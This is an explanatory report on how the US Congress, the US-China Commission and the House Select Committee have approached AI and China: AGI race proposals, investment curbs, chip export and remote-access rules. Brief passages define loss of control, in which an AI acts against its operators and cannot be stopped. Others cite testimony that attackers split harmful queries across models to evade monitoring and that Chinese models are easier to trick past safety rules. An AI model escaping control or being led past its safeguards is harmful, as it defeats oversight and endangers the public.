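# Positions of the US Congress and its commissions on AI engagement with China

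## How Congress and its commissions take positions on AI and China

Since 2021, members of the US Congress, its committees and the commissions that advise it have taken positions on how the country should deal with China over artificial intelligence (AI). Some want the United States to race China to more capable systems. Others want to stop sales of advanced chips to China, keep Chinese AI off government computers or end joint research. Fewer want American officials to talk with Beijing about dangers both countries face.

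These positions differ greatly in weight. Congress makes law only when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it (or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto). A commission's report, a committee's investigation and one member's bill are not law, though journalists often attribute all three to "Congress".

### Who speaks, and with what force

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, or US-China Commission, in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, a podcast interview, commissioner Mike Kuiken said that Congress approved closer trade but wanted a body to monitor both China and the executive branch.

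Under the statute in the Commission's *Charter*, the Speaker of the House, the House minority leader, and the Senate majority and minority leaders each choose three of the twelve members. Republican and Democratic leaders therefore fill six seats each, whoever won the last election. Under the statute, members should have expertise in national security and US-China relations. Kuiken was national security adviser to the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer. Leland Miller, whom the Republican Speaker Mike Johnson appointed, runs a firm that collects data on China's economy.

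The Commission's job is to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security, so it will tend to look for threats first. Congress listed eleven subjects for the yearly report, from weapons proliferation to food safety. Cooperation with China appears under energy research and product safety. The list includes technology transfer but does not name AI.

The Commission sends Congress its findings by 1 December each year, with recommendations for Congress, the president or both. It can hold hearings and ask federal agencies, including the CIA, for information. It cannot compel anyone to act, and the statute does not require Congress or the president to reply. Its influence depends on its research and on agreement across party lines. For the *2021 Report to Congress*, the commissioners heard 75 witnesses at seven hearings and made 32 recommendations, and all eleven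 members then in office voted for the report. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, has a chapter on China's bid to control the AI "stack", the layers of technology from chips to finished AI systems.

The House's select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee) is newer, set up in January 2023, and its members are sitting representatives. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), it has "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution", so it cannot report a bill (send it on to the full House). It can draft legislative proposals but must hand them to other committees. A "Select Committee bill" in the press is a bill that its chair or another member introduced in their own name.

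The *Rules of the Select Committee* allow the chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP to compel evidence by subpoena, a power that does not appear in the US-China Commission's charter. The committee adopts reports by majority vote, and members who disagree may file dissenting views. The Speaker appoints up to 24 members and consults the minority leader on eleven of them, so the majority party can adopt a report alone, which neither party's appointees can do on the Commission.

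The House also gave the Select Committee a more combative task when it renewed the committee for 2025 and 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025), the task changed from investigating the Chinese Communist Party's progress and its competition with the United States to recommending ways of countering the party's threats. The renewal expires with the present Congress, and the committee's findings are due by 31 December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, as Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) noted, so a new majority will decide whether the committee continues.

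Standing committees are permanent committees, such as the Senate Banking Committee. Unlike the Select Committee, they can amend bills, vote on them and send them to the floor. Their chairs can also block a bill by never calling a vote on it. A single member can introduce a bill, sign a letter or give a speech without a committee's support, so a new bill is weak evidence of what Congress thinks until other members sponsor it or a committee approves it.

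Congress sometimes sets up a temporary commission to answer one question. One was the Trade Deficit Review Commission, from which the US-China Commission took over staff and offices. Another was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which delivered its final report in 2021. Once such a commission closes, no office remains to press for its recommendations.

### From recommendation to law

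Limits on American investment in China, for example, began as a recommendation and became law. Supporters of the limits worry that American investors bring Chinese technology companies contacts, management advice and prestige as well as money.

In November 2021 the US-China Commission asked Congress to consider a law that would screen the movement of critical supply chains and production to China, including the related American investment, and let the president prohibit transactions. This was one of the Commission's ten key recommendations. The Republican John Cornyn and the Democrat Bob Casey had already proposed such screening in the U.S. Senate's *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2021* (2021), dated 26 May. The 2026 update of the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2024) describes how lawmakers had earlier weakened or dropped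 similar provisions from a 2018 law, partly under pressure from business. The Commission lent bipartisan backing to an idea that already had sponsors, so judging its influence only by a later law's resemblance to its advice could easily overstate it.

The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing in September 2022 but, as with most bills in committee, never voted on the investment bill. Congress shelved it while focusing on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises domestic chip making, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Congress Outlines Scope of Notification Process for Outbound Investment* (2023).

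The sponsors then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. On 25 July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add an investment measure to its version. By then the sponsors had narrowed the measure so that investors would only have to notify the Treasury of certain deals. *Insight into the Senate's Outbound Investment Mechanism*, from the think tank CSIS, took the vote as a sign of unity on China. But the House and Senate have to negotiate a common text from their separate versions of the NDAA, and the negotiators left the measure out.

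Two weeks after the Senate vote, President Biden issued an executive order on the same subject. The Treasury's rules under that order took effect in January 2025 and prohibit some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum technology, while requiring investors to report others. But a later president can revoke an executive order, and Miller complained to ChinaTalk that without a statute the country still had no durable mechanism.

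Congress needed two more attempts to pass curbs on investment in China. A deal to put the measure into the next NDAA collapsed late in 2024. In September 2025, *China investment curbs hit roadblock in Congress* (Mueller, 2025) reported, citing a Senate aide, that Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was blocking the measure after every other committee leader with a say had agreed to it. Negotiators usually want the leaders of each committee with a stake in a measure to clear it before it enters the final NDAA, so a leader's objection can stop a proposal without any public vote.

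Congress enacted the measure in December 2025 as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, four years after the Commission recommended it, but in a much narrower form. The Commission had wanted the government to examine supply relationships with China in general. Congress instead passed rules on investment in a handful of technologies, including AI, and limited those rules to seven years. According to the law firm Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025), the act mostly writes the Treasury's existing approach into law, and most investors will see little change in the near term. Congress gave the Treasury 450 days, until about March 2027, to write new regulations, and left it to define which AI technologies they cover.

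Lobbyists can also get a measure removed at the last stage. In 2025 Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, campaigned with White House support against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before any went to China. Negotiators removed it from the same NDAA that carried the investment rules. But in early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that three other bills, on chips, chip-making equipment and the tracking of exported chips, had the approval of every leader who needed to agree. They were not yet law because both chambers still had to pass the NDAA for fiscal year 2027.

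### What "engagement" can mean

Most of the dispute over AI concerns four ties between the United States and China other than investment, and people call all of them "engagement."

A risk dialogue is a series of talks between governments about dangers that both sides face. In such talks, American and Chinese officials might agree, for example, to warn each other when an AI system causes a serious accident. The talks could cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and the operators cannot correct or stop it.

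Researchers can work together, for example when a professor in California and a professor in Beijing write a paper on image recognition, or when their universities run a joint laboratory.

Americans can use Chinese models (the trained programs behind chatbots and similar tools). The No Adversarial AI Act is one attempt to stop federal employees from doing so, for example by asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to summarise a document. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) concluded that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China and that its model censors answers to suit Beijing. Some Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numerical values that training produced, change them and run the model on their own machines. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model on an American server need not send data anywhere, but it may well keep the censorship.

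American companies can sell chips, or access to their models, to China, subject to export controls, the US rules that forbid such transfers or require a licence for them. Nvidia, for instance, had licences to sell its H200 chip to China, though Eastland reported that the company had stopped doing so. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), relaying CNBC, described the US-China Commission's finding that Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely, in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this practice the same week.

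Access to American models raises a separate worry about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of that model's abilities. A customer can collect the training data by asking an American model enough questions. The Select Committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation unlawfully.

Much of the urgency in these arguments comes from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains. Definitions vary between documents, and no system is yet universally accepted as AGI. In 2024 the US-China Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

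A member of Congress can oppose one kind of engagement with China and favour another without contradiction. Selling chips makes Chinese developers, and perhaps the Chinese military, more capable, while an agreement to report accidents need not do so. A senator who votes against every chip sale can therefore also urge the president to open a dialogue on AI risk, much as the United States kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union during the Cold War while negotiating limits on nuclear missiles. Another member may favour chip sales, believing that Chinese companies would otherwise build their own chips, but expect nothing from talks because they doubt that Beijing would keep its word.

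The four affect one another. Researchers who work together on making AI safer may also learn how to make it more capable, and Beijing might make talks conditional on looser chip controls. A member who wants a risk dialogue may then have to decide how much to concede on the other three to get it.

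## The 2024 recommendation of a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Commission (USCC) asked Congress to fund a national race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime US programme that built the first atomic bombs. The recommendation takes up three sentences and two bullet points in a report of nearly 800 pages, and critics have mostly objected that the commissioners gave little argument for it.

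### What the Commission asked for

The summary volume of the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists ten of the commission's 32 recommendations as the most important. The first is for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Mike Kuiken, the former Schumer adviser, told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners. All twelve commissioners then voted for the report as a whole, so the vote does not show how strongly each of them felt about AGI.

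MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted six recommendations about competition with China over emerging technology, including the one on AGI. Most of the other five would restrict Chinese companies or investors, for example by keeping them off the boards of American start-ups. The AGI recommendation contains no restriction on China and concerns only what the United States should build. It proposes no change to policy on chip sales, Chinese models, joint research or government talks.

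The commissioners defined AGI as a system as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains, and added that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that these are two different goals in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a critique he posted the same day. A program that drafted contracts as well as a typical lawyer, proved theorems as well as a typical mathematician, and did every other kind of mental work equally well would arguably meet the first half of the definition. It would have to beat the best lawyer and the best mathematician alive to meet the second half. Years might separate the two, and a contractor would want to know which one the government was paying for. The Commission has kept its definition and restated it in *Two Loops* (2026), a USCC research paper on China's open models.

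The commissioners wanted Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and money to spend on leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, which suits data-centre builders badly because they have to order turbines and chips years ahead and want customers who have committed in advance. The commissioners did not specify a sum. Kuiken told Axios that they had left the details to the executive branch, and that both the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had relied on contracts with industry.

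Private companies did some of the work of the original Manhattan Project. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built and ran the wartime plutonium plant at Hanford. But the army directed the work, and the government owned the plants and the bombs. The commissioners did not specify who would own an AGI that a company had built under contract. Commissioner Kuiken's remark that he would rather have "the United States government with this capability" suggests that he expected the government to hold it.

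They also asked Congress to have the secretary of defense give AI a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority ratings for defence orders. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, federal agencies can attach a priority rating to a contract. A company that receives a rated order must normally accept it, deliver it ahead of unrated orders if it cannot meet every deadline, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. Most rated defence orders carry the lower rating, DO. DX orders take priority over these, and the Pentagon reserves the DX rating for a short list of programmes. In 2007, it gave the rating to the armoured trucks that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs.

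The commissioners wanted the DX rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", a phrase that could cover chips, servers, cooling equipment and perhaps power plants. The rating moves a buyer up the queue but does not increase production. If a manufacturer had promised its next ten electrical transformers to a chain of hospitals, and a data-centre builder placed a DX order for the same ten, the hospitals would have to wait. The rating also has little force abroad. The Pentagon cannot order a factory in Taiwan to change its schedule, and the technology chapter of the USCC's report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced chips that American companies design.

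### The case for going first

The commissioners did not spell out their reasoning. The recommendation makes sense only if AGI is achievable fairly soon, the first country to have it gains a lasting lead, China is trying to build it or is at least likely to get it, and a government programme would get there sooner than companies would on their own.

The commissioners gave no date for AGI and no probability. In the chapter's pages on AI, the term AGI appears only in the recommendation. The rest concerns AI that businesses and armies already use, from chatbots to drones that recognise targets. The economic estimate the commissioners quote, up to $4.4 trillion a year for the world economy, comes from the consultancy McKinsey and is not about AGI. Kuiken told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which describes what companies are attempting but not how close they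 are.

Lovely doubted that the commissioners were equipped to judge. He found that they had treated OpenAI, a company, as a model and referred to a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. Both errors are in the chapter. They make it harder to trust the Commission's claim that AGI is near, though they do not prove that it is far off.

A supporter could answer that a government need not be sure AGI is possible before funding it. The United States started work on the atomic bomb without knowing that one could be built, because it feared Germany would get one first. By that reasoning, which seems sound, even a modest chance of AGI could justify some spending. But the physicists of 1942 knew what they were trying to make, and they could test a bomb by seeing whether it exploded. An official deciding whether a contractor had delivered AGI would have no such test, because the two halves of the definition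 conflict.

The commissioners argued harder for the claim that the first country to reach AGI will stay ahead. They wrote that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will shift the balance of power and profit far into the century. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, similarly told Reuters that countries that were first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power.

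One example of such a lead in the chapter is Nvidia's. The company has been developing CUDA, the software programmers use to work with its chips, since 2004. Four million developers now use CUDA, so customers buy Nvidia's chips to run the software they know, and more developers learn it to reach those customers. But the USCC also described leads that shrank. After the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from Google's licensed Android software in 2019, American technology publications expected lasting harm to the company, but five years later Huawei's replacement ran on more than 900 million devices. By June 2024, some analysts thought two Chinese models had matched GPT-4 on certain measures, roughly fifteen months after OpenAI released it.

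The Manhattan Project itself is an awkward precedent here. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet test of 1949.

AGI could differ from other technologies because it could do the work of AI researchers. A country that had it could run a million copies around the clock to build the next system, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. Many people who expect AGI soon rely on this argument, but the commissioners did not make it. Without it, their claim about first movers applies as much to batteries and quantum computers as to AGI, and gives no special reason for a crash programme.

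### Is China racing to AGI?

"China is racing towards AGI," Helberg told Reuters on the day the report came out. He had given an opening statement at the USCC's 2024 hearing *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, which the report's technology chapter draws on. He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI systems to the American military and could expect work from such a programme.

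Lovely checked the report and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He concluded that the report contained no evidence for Helberg's statement. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment. Lovely added that he was not claiming the opposite, but wondered why the commissioners had left out solid evidence if it existed.

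The chapter supports his claim. The commissioners documented China's AI ambitions at length. They wrote that a Google program's victory over the top Chinese player of the board game Go in May 2017 jolted Beijing, and that two months later the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. They also reported that by June 2024 Beijing had put roughly $6.2 billion into a chain of data centres in the country's west, and that other investors had added more than $28 billion. A government could do all of this to improve its factories and strengthen its army. The hearing witnesses quoted in the commissioners' account of AI and Chinese research funding discuss research budgets and machine-written propaganda.

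Lovely also looked at the 2017 plan itself, which set a target of a 1 trillion yuan AI industry by 2030, or about $190 billion in today's dollars by his estimate. One market forecast already put China's AI industry at $155 billion by that year and the United States' at $224 billion. He read the target as a sign of ordinary industrial ambition, far short of the upheaval that AGI implies. This inference is weaker than it looks, because Chinese officials set the target five years before ChatGPT came out, when hardly any government was planning for AGI, and they have had plenty of time to change their minds.

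He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence later put the Soviet total at four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. By then the claim had helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up.

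The best reply is probably the one Kuiken gave in an Axios interview in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek startled American investors with a strong and cheap model. He said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that it was further ahead than anyone thought. On this view, the United States should act before it has proof, because waiting for proof would mean acting too late.

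Helberg had asserted that China was racing, whereas Kuiken's reply was that Americans should behave as if it were. This rule is reasonable for cheap precautions, such as paying more analysts to watch Chinese laboratories. But it is too broad to justify a crash programme, because no finding about China could count against it. Even if the intelligence agencies reported that Beijing had no interest in AGI, Congress would, under this rule, still have to prepare for a surprise.

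Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gave the most detailed testimony against Helberg's claim when he told the House Select Committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers do not aim at AGI. He said they treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and want it in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. He cited the 2017 plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative, both of which concern using AI across the economy. In his view, China is running several AI races at once, over how cheaply models run, how widely people adopt them and how well they work in physical machines such as robots.

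Chan supported this by comparing spending plans. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. He said the United States would have the decisive advantage if the contest came down to computing power and a race to AGI.

He did find one Chinese effort comparable to the Manhattan Project, in semiconductors. After the United States and its allies cut China off from the most advanced chips and chip-making machines, Beijing set out to build nearly the whole supply chain at home. Chinese chips made up 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more before 2023.

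Some of Chan's testimony helps the Commission's case. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, so at least some Chinese companies are trying, whatever officials want. He also attributed the Chinese emphasis on cheap and efficient models partly to official priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. If the shortage is the main reason, a supporter of the Commission could argue that Beijing is not yet racing to AGI because it lacks the means, and that it could start when its chip factories catch up. Chan also relied on published plans and known investments, which would not reveal a secret programme.

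Even so, the public evidence fits his account better than Helberg's. The Commission seems to have moved some way towards his view. In *Two Loops*, it warned that China could gain an edge from the data its factories produce when they use AI, even if American controls kept China short of the computing power to train the largest models. That is a serious worry for the United States, but an AGI programme would do little to address it.

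The dispute may matter less than both sides suppose. If AGI would give lasting power to whoever has it, Americans have reason to care whether a Chinese company could build it by 2030, and it makes little difference whether Xi Jinping ordered it to. China's intentions matter much more in judging whether an American crash programme would be a response to a Chinese one or the cause of it.

### What a government programme would add

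The commissioners' recommendation fits poorly with their own chapter. They found the United States ahead of China in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and credited this partly to the large computing resources of American companies. It is not obvious why the United States should then copy China's methods. The commissioners listed "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system" among China's weaknesses. They also quoted three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had found that most of China's government guidance funds, which mix state and private money to steer investment into favoured industries, fall short of their goals because of bureaucracy, poor management and fear of risk.

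Kuiken would presumably answer that nobody proposed copying them. The government would buy from OpenAI or Google as it once bought rockets, and the companies would keep competing with each other.

It is still unclear what federal money would add. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or some $30 billion in today's money, and nobody else would have paid for a bomb. By Chan's figures, four companies planned to spend more than twenty times that $30 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Congress would have to appropriate an enormous sum to speed them up noticeably, and a smaller sum might only replace money they would have spent anyway.

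Even without a race to AGI, though, a government can do some things that companies cannot, such as guarding laboratories against spies and clearing the way for power stations. In his testimony Chan called energy the first gap in the American AI industry. He noted that the International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use more than twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024, about 9 percent of the country's total. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 alone. Chan wanted faster permits, quicker connections to the grid and help with the supply of transformers, where a DX rating might actually help. He also proposed incentives for American companies to release open-weight models, and computing power for university researchers, who cannot afford what the companies have.

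### The danger of provoking Beijing

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which contains the best-known argument against a Manhattan Project for AI. None of the three is a natural opponent of competition with China. Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Wang was then running Scale AI, which sold data and software to the Pentagon. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

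"Superintelligence Strategy" considers how China would see an open American attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If the attempt succeeded, the United States might be able to dominate China permanently. If the Americans lost control of the system, everyone might die, including the Chinese. The paper argues that China would therefore have every reason to stop the project before it finished. China could steal the work through espionage, sabotage a model's training by hacking or, as a last resort, attack the data centres with its armed forces. The Manhattan Project's scientists worked in secret in the New Mexico desert, but a modern project would need buildings so large, and use so much power, that satellites would find them.

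Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would refrain from seeking dominance because it expected the others to sabotage the attempt. They wanted the United States to rely on this deterrence while keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and strengthening its own chip industry.

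The argument has weak points. Sabotage has to come at the right moment, and Beijing might not know which training run would be decisive. Satellite photographs would not reveal an idea that makes training ten times cheaper. Bombing a data centre in Texas would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and Chinese leaders might prefer coming second in AI to taking that risk. Hacking is a more believable threat, but a well-defended project could survive much of it.

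A defender of the Commission might add that the threat, if real, applies to private companies too, since a Chinese general who feared superintelligence would not care whether OpenAI was building it on a government contract or with investors' money. This is a fair point against treating government involvement as the source of the danger, but what a government announces affects how others read its actions. A company that wants to sell subscriptions is less alarming than a programme that Congress has named after the one that produced the atomic bomb, dedicated to "racing", and put on the Pentagon's shortest priority list. If Chan is right that Chinese leaders are not now aiming for AGI, an American programme could lead them to start.

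### Safety and talks with Beijing

The commissioners attached no safety conditions to the programme, such as requiring contractors to test their systems for dangerous abilities or show that they could shut one down. When Axios raised the possibility that humans might lose control of AGI, Kuiken answered that most people would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. His answer addressed who should have AGI but not whether they could control it. He conceded that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that the country would have to confront them.

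In the same interview, Randall Schriver, by then the Commission's vice chair, said he thought the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation and would adjust as things unfolded. He said he would be more troubled if Americans were complacent while China surged ahead.

The USCC gave a short and fairly cool account of talks with Beijing in its technology chapter. China attended the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and joined the other participants in promising a common approach to AI risks. Joe Biden and Xi agreed the same month to hold talks on the dangers of advanced AI, and their officials met behind closed doors in Geneva in May 2024. China also backed an American-led resolution on AI at the United Nations. The commissioners called this "surface-level engagement" because China had made no firm commitments on military AI. For example, it had not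 supported an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and it had not publicly answered an American official's invitation to promise that only humans would control nuclear weapons.

The commissioners finalised their text on 11 October 2024. On 16 November, three days before they published it, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi also called for more dialogue on AI. Lovely mentioned this call in his critique but warned that leaders like to exaggerate their willingness to cooperate.

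Neither the chapter's recommendations nor the ten key ones include a risk dialogue. The USCC hinted at why in its findings on foreign affairs, where it accused China of using the promise of talks on narrow shared interests to derail American competition with it. The commissioners may be right about Beijing's motives, but the United States could still gain from a deal if American inspectors or intelligence agencies could tell whether China was keeping it. The commissioners did not discuss whether that was possible.

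In 2026 Chan was no softer on competition. He supported controls on the most advanced chips and wanted American companies to stay ahead. But he also told the Select Committee that both countries should consider common safety protocols, and perhaps channels for sharing information about suspicious use of their models. He explained that someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon could split their questions between American and Chinese models, so that no single company saw enough to become alarmed. In tests, Chinese models had been easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules, so Americans have a direct interest in better Chinese practice. Chan expected the effort to be "a difficult uphill battle" because the two governments trust each other so little.

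### What followed

When Kuiken and Schriver spoke to Axios, the commissioners were presenting the report to lawmakers and officials, but Congress was busy with reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget law with a simple majority. The resulting tax and spending law of July 2025 included $150 million for AI work at the Energy Department, about as much as the four companies in Chan's comparison planned to spend every two hours in 2026. The money was to make the department's scientific data usable for AI and to begin work on models for science and engineering.

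In the NDAA it passed in December 2025, which also contained the limits on investment in China, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, explicitly including AGI. The committee was to study where the technology was heading and what it would mean for the armed forces. Neither law created the programme that the Commission had recommended.

The closest thing to the recommended programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, just over a year after the Commission's report. The order put the Energy Department in charge and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Its premise is that the United States is in a race for dominance in AI. The comparison suits the department, which descends from the wartime project and still runs the laboratory at Los Alamos. The department was to work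 with AI and computing companies, much as Kuiken had imagined.

The order, however, aims to use AI as a tool for research. Under it, the department is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform, on which AI systems can propose experiments and help to run them. The department is to apply the platform to problems in fields such as fusion energy, new materials and biotechnology. A scientist might use it to search through millions of possible battery materials and have a robotic laboratory test the best ones. This looks more like what Chan described in China than like a race to build a machine that surpasses the sharpest human minds. The order does not set AGI as a goal or give anything a DX rating.

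Trump also could not supply the congressional funding that the Commission had put first, because a president cannot appropriate money by executive order. His order makes the work subject to whatever funds Congress provides.

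## The US-China Commission's 2025 and 2026 reports on chips and Chinese models

A year after asking for a national race to AGI, the US-China Commission turned to the narrower questions of which chips Chinese companies may buy or rent and, by 2026, which Chinese models Americans may run. The commissioners mostly wanted tighter limits, but one of their 2025 proposals would have given Chinese companies a legal way to keep using advanced American chips.

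### Licences, tracking and rental in the 2025 report

The commissioners heard 50 witnesses at six public hearings for the USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), which they published on 18 November. They again approved the report unanimously, and in the *Opening Statement of Chair Reva Price* (2025) the chair attributed this to a shared commitment to a bipartisan China policy.

The US-China Commission's 2025 recommendations no longer put AGI first. According to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, the top priority was to create a single agency for "economic statecraft". It would combine the Treasury's sanctions office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses chip exports, and several smaller offices. In the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the commissioners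 argued that China keeps evading the controls and that nobody answers for the failure because responsibility is spread over so many agencies. They expected a merger to take years, so they also asked Congress for quicker changes at BIS.

The first change concerns how officials judge licence applications. Many applications to export to China now face a "presumption of denial". Officials expect to refuse, but the exporter can try to persuade them, perhaps by showing that a Shanghai hospital will use the servers to read X-rays and will admit inspectors. To make national security the priority in every decision, the commissioners wanted a "policy of denial" instead, under which officials would refuse however good the hospital's case. They accepted the weaker standard for some foreign investments. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*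 lists a "rebuttable presumption of denial" for those that might help China become self-sufficient in critical technologies.

The stricter standard would apply only to goods that already face a presumption of denial, so an administration that wanted to sell a particular chip could avoid the standard by first moving the chip to a category that BIS judges case by case.

The commissioners also wanted BIS to require tracking technology on controlled chips, so that officials could tell when a chip sold to Malaysia had gone on to China. They did not specify a method. One option is to have a trusted server in Singapore send the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal travelling at the speed of light needs at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip, and a chip that replies in ten cannot be in Shenzhen.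 A slow reply is weaker evidence, because ordinary network delays can cause one. A chip that never goes online cannot reply, though officials could treat that as a reason to inspect.

Tracking would not stop Chinese companies from remotely using chips that are legally in another country, which is a large omission. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth.

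The commissioners proposed regulating remote access and making it the only way for Chinese customers to use chips that are powerful but not banned outright. Under this shift from a "sell" model to a "rent" model, customers could no longer buy these chips but could use them through the cloud, sending their data to a data centre and getting the results back over the internet. BIS would decide how powerful a chip must be for the rule to apply, and would let cloud companies rent to Chinese customers without a separate licence for each deal. In return, the cloud companies would have to check who their customers were and report any suspected military use or espionage.

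Renting out computing power has an advantage over selling chips, since a cloud company can close a customer's account but Nvidia cannot recall a chip it has sold. But the customer keeps whatever it has already trained. Cloud companies also find it much harder to tell what a customer's computing is for than to measure how much it uses, since a simulation of airflow over a missile may look much like one of airflow over a car.

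A year later the Commerce Department did nearly the opposite. The rule it released on 16 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H200 chips come to just under 16,000 units each, so the limit equals roughly 750 of them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. BIS will decide these applications case by case, which is much more lenient than a policy of denial.

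In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule and said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The practice he called a loophole is close to what the Commission had wanted to make the normal channel. The commissioners could reply that they had only ever proposed supervised renting. But he and the commissioners also seem to disagree about whether Americans should help a Chinese laboratory train a better model at all, even if the laboratory has no military customers, and supervision does not settle that.

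Congress may be about to act on tracking, through one of the three chip bills that were waiting for the NDAA in December 2026.

One of the 2025 recommendations is in a classified annex. The public list describes the proposal only as "relating to U.S.-China advanced technology competition". Members of Congress can read the annex under secure conditions but cannot debate it in public, and outsiders cannot check the evidence. The proposal may concern AI, though the description would fit many other technologies.

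The commissioners openly called for another race, this time in quantum computing, with a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. They again argued that the first country there could gain a lasting advantage. They were franker about China's intentions than Helberg had been about AGI, writing that they were presuming that China was racing to build a quantum computer able to break encryption, and that it was probably hiding its best work. The goal is also easier to check than AGI, because a machine can be tested on whether it breaks a given code.

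### "Two Loops"

The positions on renting and licensing both rest on the assumption that a country needs many advanced chips to do well in AI. *Two Loops*, a paper the USCC published on 23 March 2026, qualifies that assumption. Ngor Luong, an analyst on the Commission's staff, wrote the paper, so it carries less weight than the reports that commissioners vote on.

Luong's first loop is digital. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge little for online use. Low prices attract developers around the world, who adapt the models and find faults in them. The laboratories learn from this and release better versions, which attract more developers. By March, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

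She compared the January 2026 prices of two models that each scored 47 on an index of model ability compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, cost $1.20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81.

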